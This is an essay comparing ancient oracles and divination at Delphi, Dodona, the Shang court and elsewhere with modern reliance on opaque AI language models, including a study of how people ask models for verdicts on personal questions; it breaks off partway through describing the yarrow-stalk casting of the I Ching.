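# Consulting Oracles and Divination, and Deferring to AI Whose Reasoning Is Opaque

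## What oracles and divination were, and what we can know about them

An oracle was a place, person or procedure through which people put questions to a non-human source, usually a god. The word also covers the answer. Oracles were one form of divination, which is any recognised method of getting hidden knowledge from signs, chance procedures or inspired speech. Greek cities, Roman magistrates and the kings of Assyria and early China used divination in public business, and private people used it to decide about marriages, journeys and illnesses. The person or state that puts the question is called the consultant.

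Writers have defined divination differently. In *On Divination* (44 BC, translated by William Falconer in 1923), the Roman statesman Cicero defined it as the foresight and knowledge of future events. That is narrower than what most consultants wanted, since they often asked what they should do or which god they had offended, and neither question calls for a forecast. In *Divination* (2019), the anthropologist Diana Espírito Santo instead treats it as a way of reaching answers to "a personal or social quandary". On this view, a diviner may diagnose a problem or try to change its course, as well as predict events.

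Deference means adopting an answer because the source gave it, without weighing the reasons oneself. A man who asks Zeus whether to marry, and marries because the answer is yes, has deferred. If he hears yes but then thinks about the woman and the dowry and decides for himself, he has consulted the oracle without deferring to it. A source is opaque if the consultant cannot inspect how it reaches its answers. Deference and opacity often occur together, but not always. People defer to accountants whose calculations they could check, and they often ignore opaque sources.

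### Cicero's division, and lots

In the first book of Cicero's dialogue, his brother Quintus defends divination. He divides it into two kinds, one dependent on art and the other on nature. Diviners who practise an art have learned from observation which events follow which signs, and they use known signs to infer unknown events. Quintus counts among them soothsayers who read entrails, interpreters of lightning and prodigies, augurs who watch birds, and astrologers. Natural divination requires no training or record of past signs. It comes in dreams or frenzy, when the mind is unguarded or excited, and Quintus includes inspired oracles in this kind.

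The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to believe the answer. Quintus claims that the arts grew out of almost countless observations in which the same signs came before the same results. If that were true, a sceptic could ask for the records and check them for the correlation. An inspired prophet has no rule that anyone could test in this way, so the consultant can judge only by the prophet's past successes. Quintus doesn't think he has to explain how either kind of divination works. He says physicians use scammony root as a purgative without knowing why it works, and he takes the same attitude to the markings on a liver: "I see their power and that is enough."

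Lot divination fits the scheme badly. It uses a chance procedure to select the answer, such as drawing a token from a jar, throwing dice or counting out stalks. Quintus first lists lots among the arts (Falconer translates the Latin word for lots as "oracles"). Later, he assigns oracles to the natural kind but excludes those given by "equalized lots", which he defends separately on the ground that a god might guide the draw. It is simplest to treat lot divination as a separate kind, because neither learning nor inspiration selects the answer, though interpreting the answer often requires learning. The categories also overlap in practice, and Espírito Santo remarks that most forms of divination arguably need both inspiration and skill.

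### The main practices

At Delphi, in central Greece, a priestess called the Pythia sat on a tripod in the temple of Apollo and spoke for the god. In a chapter of *Delphi* posted by the Chalke Festival, the historian Michael Scott writes that she was a woman from the town who served for life and gave full consultations on only nine days a year, one a month outside the winter. The oracle was operating by about 750 BC, on the usual dating, and the emperor Theodosius closed it around AD 391.

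Dodona, in north-west Greece, belonged to Zeus and his consort Dione. Nobody knows how the god's answer reached the person asking. Different ancient writers mention a speaking oak, doves, ringing bronze cauldrons, inspired women and the drawing of lots. Modern attempts to fit all of these into one procedure have convinced few people.

Roman divination was largely a state activity. According to Cicero, after the Romans expelled their kings, they conducted no public business, at home or abroad, without first taking the auspices, which meant looking for signs of the gods' approval, chiefly from birds. By the first century BC, magistrates commonly used sacred chickens. An attendant threw the chickens pellets of dough, and if they dropped some of it on the ground as they ate, the sign was good. The state also appointed a board of ten men to interpret the Sibylline verses, a collection of prophecies.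 From the Etruscans it borrowed the practice of reading entrails and prodigies, which were unusual events taken as signs from the gods.

In China, diviners of the late Shang dynasty (roughly 1250 to 1050 BC) heated the shoulder blades of cattle and the shells of turtles, and read the cracks that formed. They often carved the question beside the cracks. The I Ching, which took shape under the next dynasty, the Zhou, is a book of texts for 64 hexagrams, figures made of six broken or unbroken lines. The person consulting it selects a hexagram by sorting yarrow stalks or, in later practice, tossing coins. Assyrian kings of the seventh century BC asked the sun god Shamash yes-or-no questions. A diviner then killed a sheep and compared the marks on its liver and other organs with written lists of omens.

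The last practice is modern. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of central Africa between 1926 and 1930 and described their poison oracle. In his account, which Espírito Santo summarises, the operator gave a fowl a dose of poison made from a forest creeper, asked a question, and took the answer from whether the bird lived or died. The verdicts had the force of law, and a man who wanted to avenge a killing could not act without one.

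### Stories about Delphi

Evans-Pritchard watched the consultations he described. We have no comparable account of Delphi. Classical Greek writers assumed that their readers knew how a consultation went, so they did not explain it. The writers who give details mostly lived under Roman rule, when by their own account the oracle had declined, and they contradict one another.

The answers are no better attested than the procedure. Two large modern collections contain 615 and 535 of them, according to Julia Kindt's *Revisiting Delphi*. Most of the famous ones appear in stories. In one that Kindt retells, the Pythia told the Spartan Phalanthus that he would win a territory and a city when he saw rain fall from a cloudless sky. He failed several times and despaired. Then his wife Aethra, whose name means "Clear Sky", wept over him as he lay with his head in her lap, and that night he took Tarentum.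 The events belong to about 710 BC, but Kindt's sources for the tale, Plutarch and Pausanias, wrote more than eight centuries later, when it was well known that Tarentum had become a Greek city. Kindt notes that the prediction comes true in all but one of such stories, which is a good reason not to use them as a record of how often the Pythia was right.

Joseph Fontenrose, a classicist at Berkeley, tried to sort the material in *The Delphic Oracle* (UC Press, 1978). He used four classes:

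- Historical responses are those that the Pythia gave within the lifetime of the earliest writer or inscription to report them.
- Quasi-historical responses belong to historical times, but the earliest report comes from somebody born too late to have known of the event at first hand.
- Legendary responses belong to the world of myth, like the one Agamemnon received about the Trojan War.
- Fictional responses are the inventions of poets, playwrights and other authors for their own works.

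Fontenrose used the first label, "historical", only to indicate how close the witness was to the event. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in September 1979, he insisted that it did not mean "authentic".

The responses with early witnesses are mostly plain instructions and statements, while the riddling predictions appear mostly in texts written long after the events. An online table by the historian Lisa Raphals lists the 75 responses that Fontenrose classed as historical. By its labels, 46 of them concern only cult, such as whether to found a festival, move a sanctuary or honour a god. Only nine touch on war, though these include an important one, the response to the Spartans when they asked in 431 BC whether to fight Athens. Among the more unusual questions, Chaerephon asked whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the emperor Hadrian asked where Homer was born. The table lists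 the three responses to Phalanthus about Tarentum as quasi-historical, with the mark Fontenrose used for those he thought were not genuine.

Fontenrose rejected as unhistorical almost every response from the oracle's first three centuries, roughly 750 to 450 BC. Peter Green, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in April 1979, thought this absurd. Those were the years of Delphi's greatest prestige, and Green could not believe that kings and cities had sent so much treasure in return for routine advice about sacrifices. Fontenrose replied in a letter that September that no verifiable response from any oracle resembled the ones in Herodotus, and that nobody could establish Herodotus's reliability from Herodotus alone. Green raised a better objection in his answer to the letter than he had in his review. Hardly any contemporary writing about the Pythia survives from the disputed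 centuries, so hardly any response from them could qualify as historical, whatever she had said.

Each of them has a point, but the four classes obscure how much the evidence varies. The quasi-historical class groups the oracles in Herodotus about the Persian invasion of 480 BC with the ones in Plutarch about Tarentum, though the risk of invention is very different in the two cases. Herodotus wrote within about half a century of the invasion, and many Athenians who remembered it were still alive when he was collecting his material. Even Fontenrose admitted that a forger would have found it hard to pass off false oracles about so public a crisis. None of the early answers is verified, but some have much weaker support than others, and the classification cannot prove that any particular one is false. Kindt would go further and set the question of authenticity aside, since the Greeks themselves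 did not neatly separate the real from the imagined in these accounts. That may be right for a study of Greek thought, but anyone who wants to know what a consultant could expect to hear at Delphi still has to ask which answers the Pythia gave.

### The lead tablets of Dodona

At Dodona, a different kind of evidence survives. From the late sixth century BC, people consulting the oracle scratched their questions on small strips of lead, and thousands of these tablets have survived, though no ancient author mentions them. Dodona Online, a digital edition in preparation, counts 4,216 new tablets in the edition published in 2013. Many carry only a few letters. About 1,500 of the texts are informative, according to a chapter in Bowden and Eidinow's *Visiting the Oracle at Dodona* (2026), and some 4,000 further tablets await publication in the museum at Ioannina. Dodona accounts for almost 90 percent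 of Greek oracular consultations known from inscriptions, with some thirty times as many usable texts as Delphi.

Less than two percent of the questions are political. Most of those concern a city's domestic affairs, especially its religion, and only three deal directly with an alliance between states or with restoring peace at home. The rest concern private matters. One consultant in five asked about marriage, and others asked about children, work, illness, small business dealings or the theft of a pig. Questions about fighting usually came from a man asking whether he should join a campaign. The questions are short and follow a few set patterns.

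The familiar picture of the Greek oracle as an adviser to kings on the eve of battle comes mainly from literature. Historians and tragedians had good reason to prefer the story of Croesus of Lydia, who consulted Delphi before he attacked Persia and lost his kingdom, to a farmer's question about a missing pig. States did ask about war, as Sparta did in 431 BC, but the tablets show that such questions were a tiny share of those asked at one major sanctuary.

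It is harder to say how far that carries over to Delphi, where the contemporary evidence is biased towards public business. Cities carved Apollo's approval of a new festival in stone, while a private visitor who asked about a marriage usually left no record. Laes (2026), in *Children, Life Course, and Families on the Lead Tablets of Dodona*, calls the Dodona tablets probably the best random sample available of what concerned people in Graeco-Roman antiquity, but they are imperfect too. The journey was long and expensive, some consultants may have had a fellow pilgrim write for them, and people reused the strips, with up to ten questions on one piece of lead. The biggest gap is that almost all the answers are missing, and most were probably a spoken yes or no. We can therefore learn a great deal from Dodona about what people asked an oracle, but almost nothing about whether the advice was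 good.

The correction also applies more to Greece than to other places. The Shang bones and the Assyrian queries are contemporary records too, made for or soon after the consultation, and in them kings repeatedly ask about enemies and campaigns. But these records come from royal courts, so they don't include farmers' questions.

### Three kinds of opacity

A language model is an AI system trained on text that answers questions by generating words one after another. It is opaque to nearly everyone who uses it. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity, which Zora Che compares with divination in *Oracles in the Machine*. A company or a state may keep the system secret. The user may lack the technical knowledge to understand it. Or the opacity may come from the nature of machine learning and the scale at which it works, so that engineers who can read every number inside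 a model still cannot fully explain why it gave a particular answer.

The distinction is also useful for the ancient cases. Priests who kept visitors out of the inner temple were practicing secrecy, and they could have ended it by disclosing what happened inside. An Assyrian king could not read a sheep's liver, but training would have helped, and a second trained diviner could examine the same liver and disagree with the first. When a sacred chicken refused its food, no expert could explain how its behavior was connected to the consul's plans, so a doubtful consultant could only compare the answers with what happened.

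Che also points out that divination was opaque because human knowledge was limited, while algorithms are opaque partly because of the organisations that built them, whose objectives users cannot discover and may not share.

People now compare AI to oracles because its users seem to be in a similar position to those who consulted oracles. Someone asks a model in ordinary words about an illness, a contract or a marriage, receives a fluent answer, and has to decide what to do without seeing how the model reached it. Che calls the black-box model "an alluring oracle", and the philosopher Carissa Véliz has written a book on the likeness.

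## Putting the question

A person who consulted an oracle had already made part of the decision, and the wording of his question shows how much of it he was handing over. A man who asked Zeus whether to marry a certain woman had chosen the woman and left the god to answer only yes or no. A man who asked which god would give him children had decided that he wanted them and was asking for instructions.

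### The two forms at Dodona

Most of the questions on the lead tablets follow one of two patterns. The consultant asks either "Is it better and more advantageous to do X?" or which gods to pray and sacrifice to in order to get X. According to Bowden and Eidinow, Greeks everywhere shared these patterns from the earliest oracular texts onwards.

Eidinow (2007), in *A Catalogue and Summary of Published Questions by Individuals*, translates many questions of the "is it better" kind. Parmenides asked whether he would fare better if he stayed at home. Archonidas asked whether to sail to Sicily. Around 400 BC, a man asked whether he, his children and his wife would be better off living in Kroton, a Greek city in southern Italy. The back of his strip reads "In Kroton", which is probably the answer.

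In these cases the consultant supplied the plan and the oracle approved or rejected it, so the oracle had little chance to suggest a better one. Most of the travellers in the catalogue seem to have known where they wanted to go and how they would get there. Of the 28 questions about travel, only two appear to offer the god a choice of destinations, and both are too damaged for us to be sure.

Consultants who asked "to which god" sought more information and handed over less of the decision. Evandros and his wife asked which gods, heroes or divinities to worship so that their household would do better, now and for all time, in a question reprinted by Laudator Temporis Acti (2013), a blog on classical texts. A woman called Nikokrateia, whose question appears on the Cambridge Blog, asked which god she should sacrifice to for relief from her disease. The oracle had to name a god, so it could not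 answer with a yes or no. *Five Answers Prescribing Rituals in the Oracular Tablets from Dodona* (Carbon, 2015) discusses some of the few surviving replies, which prescribe particular gods, offerings and sacrifices. But the consultant had already chosen the goal and kept control of everything except the ritual, so Nikokrateia's question left her free to see a doctor as well.

Some consultants used neither form. One, quoted in The Montreal Review's *The Ancient Oracles*, asked whether Thopion had stolen the silver, a question of fact that might later have been settled if somebody found it. Others asked whether it was better to do "what I have in mind" without saying what that was. Bowden and Eidinow's volume attributes this to the tiny writing space or to plans that were still vague, and adds that people expected Zeus to read their minds. Only these consultants knew what the god had approved,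 so nobody else could tell whether they had obeyed.

Writing the question may have been useful in itself. Drawing on modern psychology, Eidinow speculates that consultants who described their troubles in the third person ("Parmenides asks ...") could look at them from a distance and talk themselves through the choice. The tablets are too short to confirm this, but if she is right, some people had done much of their thinking before the god replied.

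### The topics at Delphi

Delphi's records are better for counting topics than for studying wording, since the table by Raphals often has to infer the question from the response. By its labels, Fontenrose's 75 historical responses divide as follows:

| Topic | Responses |
|---|---|
| Cult only | 46 |
| Cult and war together | 2 |
| War only | 7 |
| Government, including colonies, laws and treaties | 7 |
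| Wellbeing | 6 |
| Other, or no label | 7 |

Fontenrose's own classification, also in the table, places 54 of the 75 under religion, 14 under public affairs and five under personal and other matters, and leaves two unclassified. His religious group is larger because it includes five of the questions about wellbeing and one that Xenophon asked before a military expedition. People who wanted to prosper often asked which god to honour, so the same consultation can count as religion or as wellbeing.

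Questions on the same topic could leave very different amounts of the decision to the god. In many of the religious entries in Raphals's table, a city had already drawn up a proposal, such as a hymn, better ornaments for a goddess, or a declaration that a city was sacred and inviolable, and wanted Apollo's sanction. Clazomenae and Cumae left far more to the god in the early fourth century BC, when they asked which of them he chose as the possessor of Leuke. The table labels that question as cult too, although the answer decided who owned a place.

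### Xenophon and Glaucus

In 401 BC, the Athenian Xenophon received an invitation from his friend Proxenus to join the Persian prince Cyrus, who was gathering an army. In *Anabasis*, Xenophon recounts that he consulted Socrates about the invitation. Socrates worried that Athens would hold a friendship with Cyrus against Xenophon, because people believed Cyrus had helped Sparta in its war with Athens. He told Xenophon to ask the god at Delphi about the journey.

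Xenophon went and asked Apollo which gods he should sacrifice and pray to so that he would make the journey successfully and come home safe, and Apollo told him. Socrates criticized Xenophon for deciding on the journey himself and asking only how best to make it. But since Xenophon had put the question that way, Socrates said, he must now do everything the god had directed.

Xenophon made the sacrifices and sailed. Cyrus's camp claimed that the campaign was against the Pisidians, a people of southern Asia Minor, and Xenophon learned only on the march that its real target was the king of Persia. By the time he tells the story of the oracle in his account, Cyrus is dead, the Persians have seized the Greek generals, and the army is stranded at least ten thousand stadia (roughly 1,800 kilometres) from home. Xenophon did get back, so the oracle's answer was not wrong, but it had no bearing on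 whether he should have gone, which he had never asked.

Dorion, in *The Reception and Interpretation of Xenophon's Discussion with Socrates in the Anabasis*, remarks that Xenophon seems at first glance to want to get around both Socrates and the oracle. Xenophon may have had a more innocent reason for his wording. His question follows the standard "to which god" form, which many people used at Dodona without anyone accusing them of a trick. But Socrates had sent him to Delphi because the journey itself was in doubt, and the standard form assumed that he would go. Xenophon writes elsewhere that Socrates' general rule was for friends to use their own judgment where the matter was clear and to consult an oracle when nobody could foresee the consequences. By that rule, Xenophon should have asked whether to go.

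Glaucus of Sparta made a different mistake when he asked the Pythia whether he should swear a false oath to keep someone else's money. According to Herodotus's *Histories* (translated 1920), a man from Miletus had left the money with Glaucus because of his reputation for honesty. Years later the man's sons came with the agreed tokens to collect it. Glaucus said he could not remember the matter, put them off for some months, and consulted Delphi.

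The Pythia first answered Glaucus's question as he had put it. She said he would profit more for now by swearing falsely and taking the money, since death comes to honest men too. But she warned that Oath has a nameless child, without hands or feet, who pursues the liar and destroys his whole family. When Glaucus begged the god's pardon, she replied that tempting the god and doing the deed "had the same effect". Glaucus returned the money, but his family line still died out.

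This story is poor evidence for what anyone said at Delphi. As Livius' *Herodotus on Glaucus* explains, Herodotus has a Spartan king tell it to persuade the Athenians to return some hostages, and they refused. Fontenrose did not accept the response as genuine. The story is better evidence of what Greeks thought a consultant could properly ask. Glaucus knew whose money it was. He lacked only permission, and he wanted it from an authority that would share the blame. In her reply, the Pythia holds him responsible for making the request.

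### Stating both sides

The question "Is it better to do X?" slightly favours X. Diviners at the Shang court in China often stated a matter in both positive and negative forms. According to Facts and Details' *Reading Oracle Bone Inscriptions*, a full inscription begins with the date and the diviner's name, followed by the charge (the matter put to the spirits), the king's reading of the cracks, and a note of what happened. Scribes often omitted the last two parts.

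Brewminate's *The Tomb of Fu Hao* describes a charge about the king's consort, Fu Hao. The diviner declared that her childbirth would be auspicious, and then that it would not be. He made a separate crack for each version, and the king read the results. Other pairs concerned whether to build a settlement. Such pairs became rare in inscriptions from the final Shang reigns.

The evidence does not establish that pairing the charges guarded against leading questions, even though the cracks could contradict each other and show that something was wrong. The Asian Art Museum's *Fragment of oracle bone* calls the charges questions, but nothing in their grammar marks them as questions, and they may be plain statements. Shaughnessy (2022), in *The Origin and Early Development of the Zhou Changes*, argues that charges in the later Zhou period stated what the diviner wanted to happen and served as prayers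 for the spirits' help. One from the state of Chu reads, in part, "would that his person have no trouble" for the coming year. If Shang charges were similar, one charge in each pair expressed a hope and the other a fear, so the diviner was not neutral.

Shaughnessy's account also suggests that not every tradition shared Socrates' complaint. In the Zhou texts he discusses, a person was supposed to determine his intention first and then submit it to the turtle shell or the yarrow stalks. Socrates criticized Xenophon for doing roughly that.

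Greeks occasionally used pairs of opposite questions too. In the middle of the fourth century BC, the Athenian assembly had positive and negative versions of a question about farming some sacred land written on two pieces of tin. These were sealed in a gold vase and a silver one, and the Pythia had only to choose a vase. At Dodona, the man with the stolen pig also wrote his question both ways, on one strip. Nearly everyone else there who asked a yes-or-no question gave the god only one version.

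### What people ask AI models to decide

Reading the question to see what the person is handing over also works for conversations with language models, where the records run to hundreds of thousands of messages. In *LLMs as Oracles* (September 2026), Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues studied people who treat models as "all-knowing authorities on subjective personal questions". They sorted such questions into four tasks, two about beliefs and two about actions. For each task they defined an oracle role, in which the user asks the model to supply the judgment, and a non-oracle role, in which the user asks for help in reaching one. The examples below are theirs.

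| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" | Deliberator: "What perspectives might different people have on setting this boundary?" |
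| Choosing an action | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Acting, usually by writing | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

A language model sorted the messages, and two people checked its labels on a sample of 219. They agreed with the model more than 70 percent of the time, whereas random labelling across the nine categories (the eight roles and "not applicable") would have given 11 percent. That is good enough to measure large differences, though any single label may be wrong.

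The public data contained more than 68,000 prompts. Most came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024, and the rest came from ThoughtTrace, with contributions from 1,058 users in 2026. Cheng and colleagues also built a tool that let people donate their chat histories, and 52 donors gave 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

In both public collections, people treated the model as an oracle in more than 90 percent of their questions about beliefs. When they wanted to understand someone or judge an action, they almost never asked for several interpretations or for the considerations on each side. Questions about actions were split far more evenly, with oracle shares of 44 and 45 percent for choosing what to do and 56 and 52 percent for writing. These figures cover only personal questions, which made up 18 percent of the filtered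 WildChat prompts and 38 percent of those in ThoughtTrace.

The "Oracle" category here includes requests that delegate very different amounts of judgment. A person who asks for a text saying she can't make it has already decided not to go and delegates only the wording, while a person who asks whether her manager treated her unfairly may be delegating the whole judgment. The categories can also miss the mistake Socrates complained about, which was that Xenophon skipped the question of whether to go on the expedition. If Xenophon had asked a model for ways to prepare, he would have made the same mistake while using the model as a Strategist, a non-oracle role.

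Among the donors, oracle use rose fairly steadily as a share of personal questions from one three-month period to the next. Its correlation with time was 0.80, where 1 would be a perfectly straight rise. This measures how steady the rise was, not how large. The Interpreter and Decision-maker roles grew, while the Strategist role shrank. The WildChat evidence is weaker. Interpreter and Evaluator questions rose relative to other personal questions, but only Interpreter questions also rose relative to all prompts.

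Most donors misjudged how they used AI. Before seeing their results, they ranked the roles in which they used it, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common one. Random guessing among eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers. As a group, they ranked Decision-maker fourth, though it was the most common, and Deliberator second, though it was next to last. Two thirds expressed surprise at their reports. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Nineteen said they would try to rely less on AI in this way, while 25 thought their overall use of AI was about right.

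Two further studies looked for causes. In one experiment, 520 people each discussed a personal decision with an AI model. Some knew it was an AI, and others believed it was a person. Among those who knew, 20.0 percent of messages took an oracle form, compared with 11.1 percent among those who believed they were talking to a person. Most of the difference came from requests for a decision. People seem more willing to ask a machine to decide for them, but the model may also have written differently when posing as a human, which could explain part of the difference.

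The other study drew on 95,405 messages from 1,015 people who had talked for three weeks with a chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one that did neither. The oracle share was 5.4 percent with the affirming chatbot, 5.5 percent with the challenging one and 4.4 percent with the balanced one. The affirming and challenging chatbots both took sides, and users apparently responded by asking for more verdicts. Flattery alone can't explain the increase, since the challenging chatbot had the same effect. The difference is about one message in a hundred, so the effect is modest, at least over three weeks.

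Cheng and colleagues also tried to make models less oracular, and found that they gave fewer direct verdicts when told that the user wanted to work the matter out alone. Left to choose the user's goal from three options, the commercial models picked a fast answer about half the time. When 200 people compared replies, they preferred the verdicts, but they thought the less oracular replies would better help them form their own interpretation. A company that trains its models on immediate preference would therefore tend to get models that give more verdicts.

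The samples limit how widely these findings apply. All 52 donors were English speakers in the United States, recruited through a paid research site, who already used AI for personal matters and had held more than 50 conversations with it. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. WildChat over-represents heavy users, and ThoughtTrace covers a single period. Both models and users changed between 2022 and 2026, so the newer models may have prompted part of the rise. Most importantly, the study measured how people asked, not what they did next. A high oracle share is not enough to show deference, because someone can ask for a verdict and ignore it.

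Cheng and colleagues contrast models with older oracles, whose answers they describe as ambiguous and open to interpretation. That description fits Delphi as portrayed in literature better than it fits Dodona. A more reliable difference is the effort of asking. A consultant at Dodona had the whole journey to consider the question, then had to fit it on a strip of lead with room for two or three lines. One of the donors, by contrast, said of their own habit, "Right now I just type what comes to my head."

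### Rewriting a request for a verdict

Suppose a woman and her brother have inherited their mother's house. He wants to sell it, but she wants to keep it and rent it out. She asks a model, "Am I being selfish for refusing to sell?" This puts the model in the Evaluator role, because she is asking for a moral judgment. But the model has only her side of the dispute, and her question leaves out the money, which may be what her brother cares about most.

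To rewrite the question, she can first separate what she doesn't know from what she has to weigh herself. She doesn't know what the house would earn after repairs and tax, or what her brother would do with his half. She and her brother have to settle how much her attachment to the house should count against his need for cash. She should also check what the question assumes. "How can I persuade my brother to keep the house?" doesn't ask for a verdict, but it repeats Xenophon's mistake by assuming that keeping the house is right.

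A better request would be:

> My brother wants to sell the house we inherited, and I want to keep it and rent it out. What would each of us gain and lose either way? Which facts should we find out first? What might matter to him that I have left out? Please don't tell me who is right.

The model can now supply information and point out gaps, and the family still decides. But she leaves it to the model which considerations to list and how much space to give each. Like the Shang diviners, she could put the question both ways, asking for the best case for selling in one conversation and the best case for keeping in another. If a point that seems decisive appears in only one of them, she can ask about it next.

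## How the answer was produced at Delphi, with the I Ching and by an AI model

At Delphi, a priestess spoke the answer. People who use the I Ching count stalks to select a passage from the book, and a language model calculates its reply one piece of text at a time.

### A consultation day at Delphi

Modern accounts of a consultation at Delphi, such as Michael Scott's chapter posted by the Chalke Festival, have to combine details from different centuries. Several of these details come from Plutarch, who was a priest at Delphi around AD 100.

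Consultations took place on the seventh of the month because Apollo's birthday fell on the seventh day of a spring month. People believed the god spent the three winter months away in the far north. When the oracle was busiest, two Pythias shared the work and a third stood by, but by Plutarch's time one was enough.

The Pythia bathed at dawn in a spring near the sanctuary, then burned laurel leaves and barley meal in the temple. Around the same time, the priests sprinkled cold water on a goat to find out whether the god was willing. If the goat shivered, they sacrificed it on the altar outside, so the waiting crowd knew the session would go ahead. Plutarch describes one occasion when the priests forced the result by drenching the goat. The Pythia then answered in a harsh voice, and Plutarch thought something had clearly gone wrong. People at Delphi evidently took the test seriously, even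 though the priests could manipulate it.

Delphians consulted the oracle first, followed by Greeks whose cities or tribes belonged to the council that governed the sanctuary, then other Greeks, and finally everyone else. Delphi could also grant a city or a person the right to go to the front of their group. The people of Chios were given this right after they donated a giant altar to the sanctuary. They later carved a record of the right on the altar, which the queue very likely passed. Lots decided the remaining places. With so few sessions a year, a visitor near the back on a busy day might have to wait until the next month.

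Each person who consulted the oracle bought a sacrificial cake, and its price was in effect the fee. An agreement of 402 BC with Phaselis, a city in Asia Minor, set the price at seven drachmas and two obols for the city and four obols for a private citizen. A drachma was six obols, so the city paid eleven times as much. Four obols was about two days' pay for an Athenian juror, and a private visitor also had to pay for the journey and an animal to sacrifice. In about 370 BC, the island of Sciathus got lower prices of two drachmas for the state and two obols for a citizen.

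When his turn came, a visitor from outside Delphi entered the temple with a Delphian who acted as his representative, and made another sacrifice at the hearth inside. The priests told him to think pure thoughts and speak words of good omen, and then he could ask his question.

### Who composed the reply

Nobody is sure where the consultant was at that moment. An Athenian cup of about 440 BC shows a mythical king standing in front of the seated prophetess, which suggests people spoke to her face to face. But Herodotus and Plutarch mention a room inside the temple where visitors sat. If the Pythia was somewhere else, a priest may have carried the question in to her and brought back the answer.

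A still popular account says that the Pythia raved and the priests turned her cries into verse. It has some support. Many of the replies in literature are in polished hexameters, the metre of Homer, but Plutarch says that the Pythia of his day grew up in a poor peasant home and had no special training. The priests also met visitors from all over the Greek world, so they may have picked up enough news to make good guesses. Scott has some sympathy with this idea but points out that it explains only how Delphi stayed successful, because when people first began to consult the oracle, hardly more news reached Delphi than anywhere else.

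The evidence that the Pythia raved is poor and comes mainly from Roman poetry of the first century AD and from Christian writers hostile to the oracle. Plutarch, who knew the oracle firsthand, says that she felt calm after a session, and he describes her voice as strange only in the story of the drenched goat. The idea that she raved may come partly from translation. Plato called her inspiration *mania*, a word that Greeks connected with prophecy, and Latin writers translated it as *insania*, which meant madness.

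Fontenrose rejected both the frenzy and the priestly rewriting. According to UC Press's summary of his book, he argued that the Pythia gave clear and coherent replies directly to the people who consulted her. In *Anthropology and Spirit Possession* (1995), the classicist Lisa Maurizio compared her with people in other societies who speak for a spirit, and argued that no ancient source describes anyone but the Pythia issuing the oracles. In *Believing in Oracles* (2018), Bowden writes that scholars now generally accept that she answered enquirers directly and that her words were "entirely comprehensible", though some still disagree.

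Even if the Pythia spoke directly to those consulting her, her answers could still have been edited. The geographer Strabo, writing around the time of Augustus, says that she spoke in both prose and verse, and that poets working for the temple put the prose replies into verse. They could only have done this if her prose was already intelligible. Envoys from cities also took home a written copy, and somebody could have changed the wording of any copy. The newer view seems right about who answered, but a city may not have received exactly what she said.

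If the Pythia heard the question and replied in her own words, she could have drawn on what she knew about sacrifices, neighbouring cities and the kind of reply consultants expected. She could have told a city which god to honour without being in a trance.

### The vapour hypothesis

Another old explanation is that the Pythia breathed an intoxicating gas. The earliest surviving mention of a chasm below her seat is from the first century BC, when the historian Diodorus described a goatherd who noticed his goats leaping and shrieking near a hole in the mountainside. In his story, people who approached the hole began to prophesy, and so many jumped in that the locals appointed one woman to prophesy from a tripod that would stop her falling.

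French archaeologists dug at Delphi in the 1890s and found no chasm. In 1904, according to the University of Waterloo's *Breaking the Vapour Barrier*, the scholar Adolphe Oppé argued that there had never been one, and that no known natural gas could have produced a trance anyway. Classicists largely agreed with him for the rest of the century.

The geologist Jelle de Boer and the archaeologist John Hale revived the idea around 2000. They reported two faults crossing beneath the temple and cracked rock through which gas might have risen even without a chasm. They also found traces of methane, ethane and ethylene in the local water and in rock that springs had deposited. Doctors once used ethylene as an anaesthetic, and in small amounts it can cause a pleasant, detached state.

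Later surveys supported some of this, but not the central claim that enough ethylene escaped to affect the Pythia. *The geological links of the ancient Delphic Oracle (Greece)* (2006) confirmed that methane, ethane and carbon dioxide were escaping in the area and that a fault ran under the temple. It also concluded that the local geology was unlikely to produce ethylene at the hundreds or thousands of parts per million needed to affect the brain. It suggested that any gas-based explanation of the Pythia's behaviour should consider a shortage of oxygen in the enclosed room. *Scent of a myth* (Piccardi, Monti and colleagues, 2008) found no hydrocarbon gas reaching the surface, but suggested that earthquakes might have released carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide for limited periods in the past.

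De Boer's team defended its case in *Gaseous emissions at the site of the Delphic Oracle*, a letter to a toxicology journal. The letter answers some objections well. For instance, today's weak spring flow is a bad guide to the ancient one, because engineers have diverted much of the water to the modern town. But the letter also cites the 2006 survey as support for the view that benzene set off the trance, though the survey's abstract mentions benzene only as a possible source of a sweet smell. It explains the absence of ethylene from the rock by saying that the gas would have turned into ethane or methane. That may be true, but if the hypothesis fits both finding ethylene and not finding it, checking the rock for ethylene cannot test the hypothesis.

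The ancient evidence is also weaker than the letter suggests. Plutarch mentions a sweet smell, but the report comes from a character in one of his dialogues who is arguing for a physical theory of prophecy. The Greek word *pneuma*, which translators render as "vapour", could also mean breath, wind or an invisible force that no one expected to have a smell.

Small amounts of gas may well have escaped at Delphi, but no one has proven that they intoxicated the Pythia. If she spoke calmly and clearly, there is little that intoxication would help explain. Even if gas did affect her, that would explain only her state of mind, not why her advice about a festival or a sacrifice made sense to the people who had asked.

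The Athenians once asked the Pythia only to choose between two sealed vases, so her knowledge could not affect the answer. Bowden says that to an outsider this was no different from tossing a coin, and he compares it to consulting the I Ching.

### Casting a hexagram

People cast a hexagram from the bottom line up. In the traditional method, each line gets a score of 6, 7, 8 or 9. A 7 is a solid line and an 8 is a broken one, and both stay as they are. A 9 is a solid line that changes into a broken one, and a 6 is a broken line that changes into a solid one. If any line changes, the cast gives two hexagrams.

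The person casting starts with 50 yarrow stalks, sets one aside and uses the other 49. Shaughnessy sets out the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. Divide the stalks into two bundles without counting them.
2. Take one stalk from the right-hand bundle and put it between two fingers of the left hand.
3. Count off the left-hand bundle in fours until one, two, three or four stalks remain, and keep those.
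4. Do the same with the right-hand bundle.
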